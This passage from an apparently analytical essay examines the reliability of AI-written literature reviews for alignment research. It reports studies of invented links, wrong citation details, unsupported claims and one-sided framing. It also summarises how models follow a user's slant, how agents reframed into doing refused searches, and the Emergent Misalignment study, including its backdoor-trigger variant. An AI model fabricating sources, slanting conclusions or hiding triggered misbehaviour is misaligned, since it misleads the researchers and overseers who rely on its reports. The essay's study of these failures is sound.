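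These sums also assume that no single decision can waste more than 2 days. That is reasonable for a researcher choosing an experiment, but not for a company deciding whether to release a system. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast. If an AI's error ruins a training run, the developers can try again, but if it leaves a critical flaw in a safety case, they might not get another chance. When ρ is that large, even one misled decision is unacceptable. The danger is greatest for a load-bearing claim, which is one that would change a review's conclusion, or a decision based on the review, if it were false. The person who commissioned the review may not know that somebody later used it in a safety case.

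### Replies to the argument

Human reviewers also count dependent studies as if they were independent. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, and two of the three sources of correlated error they list would exist without AI: biases that human reviewers share, and assumptions and methods common to a whole field. The counting problem alone is therefore no reason to prefer a human reviewer. The case against AI has to rest on the reasons its errors may be harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues argue for these reasons but do not measure them in reviews.

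A model might do part of the counting better than a person. Finding which of 200 papers used the same dataset is tedious but fairly well defined, and a reader can verify each match. Experts could then decide how much the overlap weakens the evidence. Some developers of safety-case methods already propose recording such dependencies in Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that show how the probability of one claim depends on others.

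Another reply is that a review is one input among several. A grantmaker also reads the proposal and talks to the applicant, and a safety team tests the system itself. If only one in ten of the 200 decisions would have gone differently without the wrong claim, the most time the claim could waste falls from 400 days to 40. This reply is good when the other inputs are independent of the review, but much weaker if the expert the grantmaker calls formed her opinion by reading the same review, because the grantmaker then repeats the reviewer's counting mistake.

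Readers who know that AI-written work contains errors may also trust it less. The main harm might then be wasted effort, with a hundred reviews changing people's minds no more than a few good ones would. But readers who cannot tell which claims are wrong have to discount the accurate ones too, and they won't know to discount any of them if the author does not disclose the use of AI.

The remaining reply is that the argument has most force later in automation, when agents take over much of the critical fuzzy work. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents run experiments and generate tests, while humans do most of that work and put the safety assessments together. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike expects a gradual transition in which developers can adapt their safeguards as the models improve, although he accepts that fuzzy tasks such as research taste could become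 a bottleneck.

This reply supports delegating searches and extraction now, with people judging the results, but offers much less support for asking a model what a whole literature shows. In Bowkis and colleagues' scheme, weighing the evidence as a whole is among the last tasks humans delegate, yet a researcher who asks a deep-research tool for a verdict on lie detectors is already delegating it.

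## How often the citations are fabricated or wrong

A wrong verdict on a whole literature is hard to recognise, but researchers can find and count wrong citations. A citation can go wrong in four main ways, and a tool that rarely makes one of these errors may often make another. In a review of lie detectors, they might look like this:

| Error | Example | How a reader can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | The review cites a paper that nobody wrote | Search for the title and open the link |
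| Wrong details | The paper exists, but the review gives the wrong title, authors or year | Compare the reference with the publisher's record |
| Dead link | The paper was online, but its address no longer works | Open the link, then look in a web archive |
| Misattributed citation | The paper exists and the link works, but the paper never tested the detector on evasive models | Read the relevant part of the paper |

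Simple software can do most of the checking for the first three errors. Finding a misattributed citation takes much longer, because somebody has to read the source and compare it with the claim.

### Invented and dead links

Language models that write references from memory invent many of them. A tool with web search should do better because it can copy an address from a page it has found. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*.

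The researchers took answers to 100 research questions from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and extracted about 23,000 links. Two were deep-research tools, and the other eight were ordinary models with web search. A program requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed, so the researchers counted the link as dead. If it had no copy, they counted the link as invented.

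Between 3.0% and 13.3% of each system's links were invented. Five of the ten systems show the spread:

| System | Links checked | Invented | Once real, now dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

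Together, the two deep-research tools invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models. The higher rate mostly reflects Google's tool, which supplied 73% of the deep-research links. OpenAI's tool invented a smaller share of its links than the average ordinary model did. Two tools are too few to show that long research runs cause more invented links.

A better comparison is between two uses of the same Google model. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 4.8% of its links with ordinary search and 13.3% as a deep-research tool, so something in the longer process seems to have made it less reliable. Rao and colleagues suggest the tool may blend the addresses of several pages into a plausible new one. OpenAI's tool may avoid this by citing only pages it has visited. The researchers could not inspect either system, so both explanations are guesses.

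The number of invented links in a report depends on how many links the tool gives as well as on its fabrication rate. Google's tool gave 113 links per question, which works out to about 15 invented links in an average report. OpenAI's gave 41, of which one or two were invented.

Rao and colleagues call their rates of invention conservative lower bounds, but this is doubtful because a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as invented, which pushes the rate up. Other choices push it down, such as not counting links to sites that block automated visitors, many of which belong to academic publishers. The researchers later opened a sample of such links from another dataset in a real browser and judged nearly all of them live. For 84% of that sample, however, the browser reached only a paywall or a blocking page, which shows that the publisher's site works, but the article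 might still not exist. It is unclear whether the upward or downward errors are larger.

The other dataset covered 2,177 questions in 32 fields and three models, including the newer GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between 4.2% and 9.4% of the links failed to open, depending on the model. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The researchers took these links from data that the search tools returned. That data may include pages the answers never cited, so the figures are weaker evidence about the references a reader would see.

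Invented links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and blocked access. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the checks but kept proposing links that the program had already rejected.

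This experiment tested only whether the new links worked. A model that replaces an invented link with a real page on the same topic may turn a fabricated citation into a misattributed one. The reference list would then look better, but the error would be harder to find.

### Real papers with wrong details

A reference can also point to a real paper but get its details wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured this in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* using BibTeX, a standard format that stores a reference as separate fields such as author, year and journal.

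The researchers chose 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, each paper's title and authors' names (only the first author's where there were three or more) and asked for a BibTeX entry. They then compared nine fields in each entry with records from publishers and databases. They accepted the details of any genuine version of a paper, so a model could cite either a preprint or the journal article.

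The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries had no errors. Most of the errors were omissions, and an omission such as a missing issue number rarely stops anyone from finding a paper. The models left out 10.1% of the fields and invented the contents of only 1.8%.

The errors also clustered. An average entry had about 8.3 fields that applied to it. If errors had fallen on fields at random, the share of perfect entries would have been about

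0.836^8.3 ≈ 23%,

less than half the actual share. When a model got the author, year or type of publication wrong, it usually got the journal and the digital identifier wrong too. Rao and Callison-Burch think that in these cases the model had often described a different paper. This is a more serious mistake than a missing page number, because it sends the reader to the wrong work.

Accuracy depended heavily on how well known a paper was. The models got 92.7% of citation fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. They gave the correct year for only 67% of the recent papers. The pattern suggests that models still rely on memory even when they can search. This is a problem for alignment reviews, which depend on recent work and often need the date to show which generation of models a result describes. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 83.4%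 on the recent papers, while the other two models stayed below 60%, so better search can remove much of the gap.

Some of the scoring was lenient. An author field counted as correct if it contained the first author's surname, which the question had already supplied. When the researchers required every surname, accuracy on that field fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

Software can repair many of these mistakes without relying on a model's memory. Rao and Callison-Burch built a program that fetches a paper's official record, then had each model revise its entry against that record. The share of perfect entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revisions rarely introduced new errors. This method may help less with blog and forum posts, which often have no publisher's record.

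### Invented titles in the field's own review

The entry that a commenter criticised in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* contained both a fabricated citation and wrong details. It described the "Neglected Approaches" agenda of an organisation called AE Studio, which looks for promising alignment ideas that others have overlooked, and it listed three works:

- "Learning Representations of Alignment"
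- "Engineering Alignment: A Practical Framework for Prototyping 'Negative Tax' Solutions"
- "Self-Correction in Thought-Attractors: A Nudge Towards Alignment"

The titles were false, but each link led to a real work. The commenter listed "our actual outputs", so they were presumably from AE Studio. The list included *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*.

The false titles were plausible because they used the agenda's vocabulary. AE Studio looks for "negative alignment taxes", meaning methods that make a model both safer and more capable, and one of the titles included a version of that phrase. A reader who knew a little about the agenda might have found that title more convincing than one who knew nothing about it.

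The entry also listed a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage". The commenter could find no such work. Its URL contained the words "slug" and "example-critique-neg-tax", which look like leftover template text. This was potentially the most harmful of the four errors, because a newcomer or grantmaker skimming the entry would have believed that somebody had raised a serious objection to AE Studio's work.

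A program that only tested links would have missed the three false titles, because their links worked, but it would probably have caught the critique. Comparing every title with the page behind its link would have revealed all four errors.

It is still unclear how the false titles got into the review. The authors said they had written it themselves, but they were answering a different comment, about AI assistance in general, and did not address the titles. A language model may have introduced the errors while extracting metadata, but nobody has shown this.

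The entry now gives the correct titles, and its line for critiques is empty. The review invited corrections when it was published, and that invitation led to these changes.

Before publication, the authors asked ten friends in AI safety to review the draft of about 80 pages, and later asked 50 technical researchers for a quick review focused on their own areas. The errors still reached publication. The person who reported them seems to have had inside knowledge of the works, and most entries in a review will never have a reader that well informed.

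Four bad references among about 800 links is a rate of 0.5%. This is a minimum, because the reader reported on one entry and did not know how many others had the same problem.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

A working link to the right paper is of little use if the paper does not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in reports from 14 models with web search. A program split each report into sentences, matched them with their citations, and fetched the cited pages. For each pair, the researchers recorded whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it.

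For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of the links worked. The 11 leading commercial models also cited pages on the right topic at least 80% of the time. But those pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims they were cited for, with a median of 54%. The other three models were open-source and often failed to produce a report with citations.

If these figures are right, a reader who opens a few links and sees relevant pages learns very little about whether the report is accurate. The method deserves some suspicion, though, because several of its choices make the models look worse:

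- The judge failed a claim if it was uncertain, as well as when the source contradicted the claim or did not mention it.
- The program applied a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. A model's own inference could therefore count as a claim about the next source.
- To judge the topic, the language model saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues do not mention this limit for the factual check. If it applied there too, a correct citation to a result deep in a paper would have failed.

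The grading favored the models because the judge passed claims that were "consistent" with the source, even if the source didn't support them. The researchers reviewed 50–100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they do not report how often they agreed with it. Without that figure, readers cannot correct the results for the judge's mistakes.

The sample may also be smaller than the 130 research questions the paper describes. The rates at which models produced a usable report are all multiples of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives either figure. Each model may therefore have answered only about 30 questions in the main comparison, which would make differences of a few percentage points between models unreliable.

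The researchers all work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers. The firm does not compete with the developers of these models, but it may benefit if clients want help checking AI output. That possible benefit is a reason to look for independent confirmation, though the missing agreement rate is a stronger objection.

Even if the judge was wrong about half of the claims it failed and right about all those it passed, the problem would still be serious. The median model's share of supported claims would rise from 54% to 77%, leaving nearly a quarter unsupported.

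Other measurements are more favourable. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation that found citation accuracy of 78–94%, conducted by the creators of one of the question sets that Onweller's team used. They also cite the DRACO benchmark, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The share of unsupported claims therefore ranges from about 6% to 61%, depending on the system and the scoring. Misattributed citations are about as common as invented links at the low end of that range and many times more common at the high end.

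### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more searching helps. They ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with limits of between 2 and 150 tool calls, which are the individual actions an agent takes, such as running a search. The cited pages supported the following shares of claims:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
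| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper summarises this as an average fall of about 42%, meaning 42 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 fell by 62 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 22. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, changed fairly little up to 100, and then lost another 20. Because the paper covers only two models and reports no margins of error, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

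Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. As a model collects more pages, it becomes more likely to confuse them or to credit a fact to the wrong one. This is plausible, but the reports may also have changed. A model limited to two calls may write a short report with a few simple claims, while a model with 150 calls can make many specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. The study did not hold the claims constant, so it cannot separate these explanations.

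Under either explanation, anyone commissioning a review faces a possible tradeoff. More searching should help a tool find obscure forum posts and failed replications, but it may also make the tool's account of each source less reliable. The commercial models in the main comparison made between 73 and 211 tool calls, so the problem isn't limited to unusually long runs.

Developers have released stronger models since these studies, so the rates may have changed, but Onweller's results give little reason to assume they have improved. Claude Opus 4.6 supported 54% of its claims, compared with 77% for the older Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 supported 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2.

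### How human authors compare

Human authors also attribute claims to sources that do not support them. Medical researchers call this a quotation error, even when the author paraphrases the source. Jergas and Baethge pooled studies that had checked for these errors in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015) and found an error rate of about 25%. Their 2025 update found a rate of about 17%, with roughly half of the errors serious. At face value, the best model in Onweller's study was close to the human rate, with 23% of its claims unsupported, but the median model was far worse.

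The comparison is rough at best. In the medical studies, people read the sources and often separated minor slips from serious errors. In Onweller's study, a model passed or failed each claim and counted doubtful cases as failures. The human-written articles had also usually gone through peer review and editing, whereas the AI reports were first drafts. Medical journal articles also differ from reviews of alignment research, for which nobody seems to have measured how often human writers make citation errors.

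Skarlinski and colleagues' blind comparison of PaperQA2 with Wikipedia was fairer because the same experts graded both. PaperQA2's articles had fewer unsupported statements than Wikipedia's.

Dead links are also common in human writing. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, more than 70% of the links in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer lead to the original material. Those links had years to decay, however, while an AI report can contain dead links on the day someone receives it.

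Even at the same error rate, a report with more citations would take more work to check. At a rate of 17%, a journal article with 40 citations would contain about 7 errors, and a deep-research report with 113 would contain about 19. To find them all, the report's reader would have to check nearly three times as many sources.

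## How a review can mislead when its citations are correct

A review can mislead through selective framing even if every reference is real and every source supports the sentence that cites it. The model may drop the conditions under which a result holds, or present a finding from one test as a general claim. It may leave out critiques and studies that looked for an effect and found none. It may also give weak and strong studies equal weight, or follow the slant of the user's question. A reader who checks the citations one at a time may not notice these problems.

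### One experiment, four accurate summaries

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o some extra training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. The fine-tuned model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. For example, it asserted that AI should enslave humans, and it gave malicious advice. A faithful summary might read:

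Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without disclosing the flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight selected questions unrelated to code, and about 6% of the time to a wider, preregistered set. The effect varied in strength between models and did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

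A reviewer could instead write any of the following and cite the paper for every clause:

| Misleading summary | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned on a broad range of prompts. Such models have asserted that AI should enslave humans and have given malicious advice." | The narrow task was writing insecure code without telling the user, and most of the answers were not misaligned. |
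| "The fine-tuned models behaved inconsistently and sometimes acted aligned. The problem did not arise when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class." | What the problem was, how often it occurred, and that the original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to the selected questions. |
| "Models fine-tuned to write insecure code after a trigger became misaligned only when the trigger was present. Without it, the misalignment stayed hidden." | This was a further experiment. In the main one, the models needed no trigger. |

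The first summary would alarm a developer who fine-tunes models on harmless data, while the second would reassure one who should worry. The third might lead a safety team to search only for triggers. The paper's abstract supports all three, so a reader who checks the citation will quickly find the matching sentence and may stop there. She would notice the problem only if she looked for findings the summary omits.

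### Lost conditions and broader claims

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* that models often broaden a study's conclusions when they summarize it. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, the newest from early 2025. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and some models also summarized 100 full medical articles.

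Two experts marked each text as "generalized" if any of its conclusions made an unquantified claim about a whole category, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One trial found that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The output from LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

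Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained a generalized conclusion. The models' summaries of those abstracts contained them more often:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The scoring was strict, however. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results for four older models, and for each, the number of summaries that introduced a generalized conclusion equals the number that changed the past tense to the present. For those models, the headline measure effectively counts tense changes. Some of these changes would mislead few readers, such as replacing "was frequent" with "is common".

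The increase also came almost entirely from medicine. Subtracting the medical abstracts from the full set leaves 100 general science abstracts, 88 of which were already generalized. Given a simple request, the four older models each produced between 83 and 91 generalized summaries of those abstracts, so they added little or no generalization overall. The newer models summarized only medical texts. Alignment papers often report results in the present tense too, so these percentages are weak evidence about alignment reviews. The dulaglutide summary is the more useful warning, because a review can drop the conditions from a result about one lie detector in the same way.

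A reader may also take a generalization to mean more than its author intended. "Lie detectors catch deception" could refer to some, most or all detectors. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such unquantified claims, and describes their interpretations as misaligned.

### Making open questions look settled

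*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) found a related problem in much newer models, on questions closer to alignment research. Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at the Conference on Language Modeling. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and Zyskind excluded them from the search results. Peer reviewers had accepted the papers as new, which is good evidence, though not proof, that nobody had answered the questions before.

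Six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic answered each question twice. In one session, the user asked in an ordinary way whether anyone had studied the question. In the other, the system had to answer yes or no using the papers it had already found. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear. The gap between the two figures was at least 30 percentage points for every system.

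The ordinary answers usually described the question as open but said that related work had done most of the research. They seldom stated outright that somebody had already done all of it. In 43 cases, a model described a cited paper as answering the question or differing from it in only one important part. An independent check of the papers found that 34 of those descriptions were wrong.

Closely related work seems to cause much of the hedging. In a separate set of open questions, Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, and the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. This is a problem for alignment research, where many studies, such as tests of lie detectors on models told to lie, are closely related to an open question but don't settle it.

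Better models may not fix the problem. Zyskind gave 22 models the same papers and found that the more capable ones made more accurate yes-or-no judgements but tended to have larger gaps (the correlation between capability and gap size was 0.81). AI models judged whether each answer made it plain that the question was open, and they applied a strict standard, so the 8% figure may overstate how badly human readers would be misled. When Zyskind had other AI models read the answers and decide whether to pursue the project, they almost never advised dropping it. But they advised explaining what was new in 84% of cases when the answer did not make the question's open status plain, compared with 23% when it did. A grant applicant would then have to explain how a project differs from work that nobody had done.

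### Changes in tone

Summaries can also change a source's tone. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or older models summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. The summary's sentiment differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases. Nearly all these changes were to or from a neutral tone, and complete reversals made up at most 4% of any model's summaries. Softening a critic's "this test cannot detect deception" to "questions remain about the test" would be a change of this milder kind, but it could still affect what a reader decides to work on.

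Human writers frame their summaries too. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared people's one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles with those of 27 older systems. It counted a summary as framed if its wording or emphasis favoured one interpretation of the events. People framed 31% of their summaries on health and science, and many of the larger models exceeded that rate. A one-sentence summary leaves out nearly everything, so the rates may be lower in a long review.

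### Missing critiques and null results

Omissions are harder to measure, because a checker has to know what the answer should have included. Questions about well-known public controversies partly solve this problem, since a checker knows in advance that each has at least two sides. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference) tested AI search engines and deep-research tools, as they stood on 27 August 2025, on 168 such questions and 135 research questions from experts. The controversy questions came from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public debates.

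A language model split each answer into statements and, for the debate questions, sorted the statements into those for, against and neutral. The researchers called an answer one-sided if it lacked statements on either side. They also measured how many relevant statements had no support in any of the listed sources, and how many citations supported the statements they were attached to:

| Deep-research tool | One-sided answers | Unsupported statements | Accurate citations |
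|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| You.com | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% |

An answer counted as balanced if it included at least one counterargument. GPT-5's tool wrote about 142 statements per answer on average, yet more than half of its answers to debate questions included no counterargument. Ordinary AI search engines gave one-sided answers to between 49% and 90% of the debate questions, so longer research did not remove the problem. The exception was ARI, a second You.com tool, which gave no one-sided answers, but only 39% of its citations were accurate.

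Readers would often be wrong to take phrases such as "the evidence suggests" as a sign that the writer has considered both sides. The deep-research tools seldom used very confident language in their one-sided answers, and Copilot's never did, although it had the highest rate of such answers.

These figures have weaknesses. The researchers compared their AI judge with human annotators on rating confidence and checking support, but report no such comparison for sorting statements into for and against. The rates of unsupported statements need even more caution. For three of the seven systems in the table, the share of statements that were relevant to the question and the share that were unsupported add up to exactly 100%. The two shares measure different things, so this looks more like an error in the table than a coincidence.

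Alignment reviews may be more vulnerable to omission than answers about public controversies, because critiques in the field are scarce and a tool that favours highly cited work would probably pass over them. Even when the tool opens the right paper, a summary that leans towards the beginning is likely to leave out important caveats, because authors often put limitations near the end. In 5.94% of the summaries that Alessa and colleagues tested, the content was noticeably closer to the first third of the source than to the middle.

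### Weak and strong studies given equal weight

A review can include every relevant study and still mislead by treating them all alike. Suppose three small studies each test a lie detector on 20 lies, and the detector catches 18 every time. A fourth study tests it on 1,000 lies, and it catches 600. A reviewer who gives each study equal weight would report an average detection rate of

(90% + 90% + 90% + 60%) / 4 = 82.5%.

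Counting every lie equally gives

(18 + 18 + 18 + 600) / (20 + 20 + 20 + 1,000) ≈ 61.7%.

A reader who checked the four studies would find that the reviewer had reported each one correctly. The sentence "three of four studies found detection rates of 90%" would also be true, but it would mislead her even more.

Size is only one reason to give a study more weight. If the large study used scripted lies and one of the small ones used lies that a model told unprompted, the small study might be better evidence about the systems that safety researchers worry about. The reviewer has to use judgment to decide which difference matters for the question.

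*LLMs for Academic Workflows* (2026), an evaluation of AI-written literature reviews, suggests that models often avoid deciding how much weight each study deserves. It describes a "piling up" of superficial summaries, particularly in reviews by models that can process very long texts, and finds that the models were worse than human researchers at identifying patterns and contradictions. This judgement is qualitative and does not show how often models weigh studies wrongly. But a list of summaries leaves the weighing to the reader, and a busy reader will probably count the entries on each side.

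### Following the slant of the question

A researcher's question often suggests the answer she expects. In an example from Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5's deep-research tool argued mainly for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and mainly against a ban when asked why we should not.

The tool did roughly what the user requested. Someone who asks for reasons to ban bottled water may want exactly that, and the high rates of one-sided answers in *DeepTRACE* partly reflect leading questions like this one. Such an answer can mislead when it becomes part of a review. If a researcher asks, "Why do lie detectors fail on models trained against them?" and pastes the answer into a survey, her readers see a list of failures without the question that produced it.

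A slanted request can also change what a model concludes from identical evidence. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a language model summaries of four invented datasets. One contained a real effect. In another, the apparent effect had a different cause, which statisticians call confounding. The third showed no effect in a large sample, and the fourth was too small to settle the matter. The model received each dataset with four different instructions, 30 times for each combination. A second model then judged how often the report's conclusion about the data was wrong:

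| What the data showed | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Told to look for support | Told to look for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| A confounded effect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Sample too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

When told to look only for faults, the model cited features such as the sample size and the suspiciously uniform results as reasons to distrust a real effect, without inventing any numbers. The 100% figure is less intuitive. When told to look for support in the small study's data, the model usually declined to claim an effect, but it then described the result as a credible null, even though the study could not show whether there was an effect.

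The instructions were extreme, and few researchers who want a balanced account would tell a model to "focus exclusively on weaknesses". The judge's labels are also inconsistent. It marked 97% of the fault-finding reports on the real effect as factually wrong, but marked all of them as changing only in tone, a label that was supposed to mean the conclusion was still correct. Some mislabelling would not erase the difference between 0% and 97%, but the exact rates may be wrong.

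Mild wording may sometimes influence an agent more than an open demand. Balani and Panda describe an earlier experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct, but carried out the same search when the researchers presented it as a way of reporting uncertainty. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) also warns that a researcher's stated expectation, or an instruction to seek supporting evidence, could shape an agent's work. A safety team that asks for "the evidence that our monitoring method works" has given such an instruction, perhaps without meaning to.

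### Human reviewers are selective too

People also drop conditions and choose the most striking figure. Utrecht University, where Peters works, announced the study of overgeneralized summaries under the title *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. According to the announcement, models produce inaccurate conclusions "in up to 73 per cent of the cases". In the paper, that figure comes from one model under one prompt, and it counts conclusions broader than the original, which are not always inaccurate. At the other extreme, Claude 2 generalized no more often than the original abstracts did.

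The announcement shows that people also report selectively, so AI reviews should be compared with human ones, but careful specialists can do much better. Peters and Chin-Yee compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with the experts who summarize medical studies for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. Both had summarized the same 100 articles. The experts' summaries contained generalized conclusions about as often as the articles themselves, while the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 25% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, about 62% of the models' summaries would have, which is roughly two and a half times as many, not nearly five. The strict rule about tense also applied to this comparison.

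Readers can also allow for a human reviewer's leanings more easily than an AI's, because alignment researchers often know which colleagues are sceptical of interpretability or enthusiastic about debate. A single word in the prompt may slant an AI-written synthesis, and readers cannot see the prompt unless the author publishes it.

### Whether asking for balance helps

If a model follows the slant of a request, the user might ask for accuracy, honesty or the opposing case. The evidence on whether this works is mixed, and the results depend heavily on what the user asks for.

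General appeals for accuracy or honesty did little good. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell. Minimizing the randomness of the models' output cut those odds by 76%, but users of ordinary chat interfaces often cannot change that setting. In Balani and Panda's experiment, the request for honesty did no better than the neutral one. Both studies tested particular wordings, and the first used models that are now old, so a better prompt or a newer model might do more.

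A model asked for the opposing case will usually produce one, as the bottled-water example suggests. A user who asks for both cases can see which papers each side would cite and read them. But she should not treat a persuasive opposing case as evidence that the original claim is weak, because Balani and Panda's model produced such a case against a real effect almost every time. She still has to weigh the two answers herself.

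Models do better on narrow questions about individual papers. Zyskind asked the models to check each cited paper separately, using the full text where available, and judge how much of a research question it had answered. On the questions from newly accepted papers, the models rejected 31 of their own 34 wrong descriptions. On a larger set of constructed questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong descriptions and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. This suggests that they were distinguishing correct descriptions from wrong ones, not just becoming more critical.

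Zyskind then built new answers from each model's yes-or-no judgement and its checks of the papers. When all six systems worked from the same papers, the share of answers that plainly described an open question as open rose from 52% to 92%. Telling the models to state their judgement first raised it only to 63%, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly settled. AI readers had mixed responses to the corrected answers, so clearer wording may not always lead to better decisions.

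To check a review of lie detectors in the same way, one could give a fresh AI session one paper and one sentence from the review, then ask which models, lies and training conditions the paper tested and which of these the sentence omits. This could catch the conditions omitted from the first summary of *Emergent Misalignment*. It would not reveal a critique that the tool never found, and estimating how many papers are missing requires a different check.

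## Whether AI-written reviews converge on the same account

A researcher who distrusts one AI-written review of lie detectors could ask two other models for reviews. If all three agree, she will probably trust their account more. How much more she should trust it depends on homogenization, the tendency of reviews written with similar models to cite the same works and give the same account.

Two reviews can resemble each other in several ways:

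| What the reviews share | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Works cited | Both cite the same 30 papers | Compare the reference lists |
| Categories and wording | Both sort detectors by whether they read a model's internal activity or its answers | Compare the headings and score how similar the text is |
| Conclusions | Both say detectors fail on models trained against them | Compare their verdicts on a fixed list of claims |

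Two AI-written reviews can cite entirely different pages and still reach the same verdict because all the pages repeat one original result. Reviews can also cite the same papers and disagree.

### Why reviews might converge

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so different models are likely to recall the same famous papers. Developers also train models to give answers that people approve of, which may lead to a similar tone and structure. A model biased towards well-known work will keep using the same few sources, and tools that query the same search index will start from the same pages.

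Reviews could also differ because the tools that write them use different search indexes. *On Low Overlap Among Search Results of Academic Search Engines* (2017) compared four academic search engines on 2,500 queries and found that no article appeared in the top results of all four for any query. The engines have changed since then, but tools that rely on different indexes may still start from very different papers.

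### Comparing reference lists

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of works on both lists by the number on at least one. If two lists of 50 works share 30, the overlap is

30 / (50 + 50 − 30) = 30/70 ≈ 43%.

Whether 43% is high depends on how many relevant works exist. Two reviewers who each picked 50 works at random from a pool of 800 would share about 3, an overlap of 3%. If the pool held only 100 works, they would share about 25, an overlap of 33%. A narrow question therefore produces similar lists even when the reviewers have no common bias.

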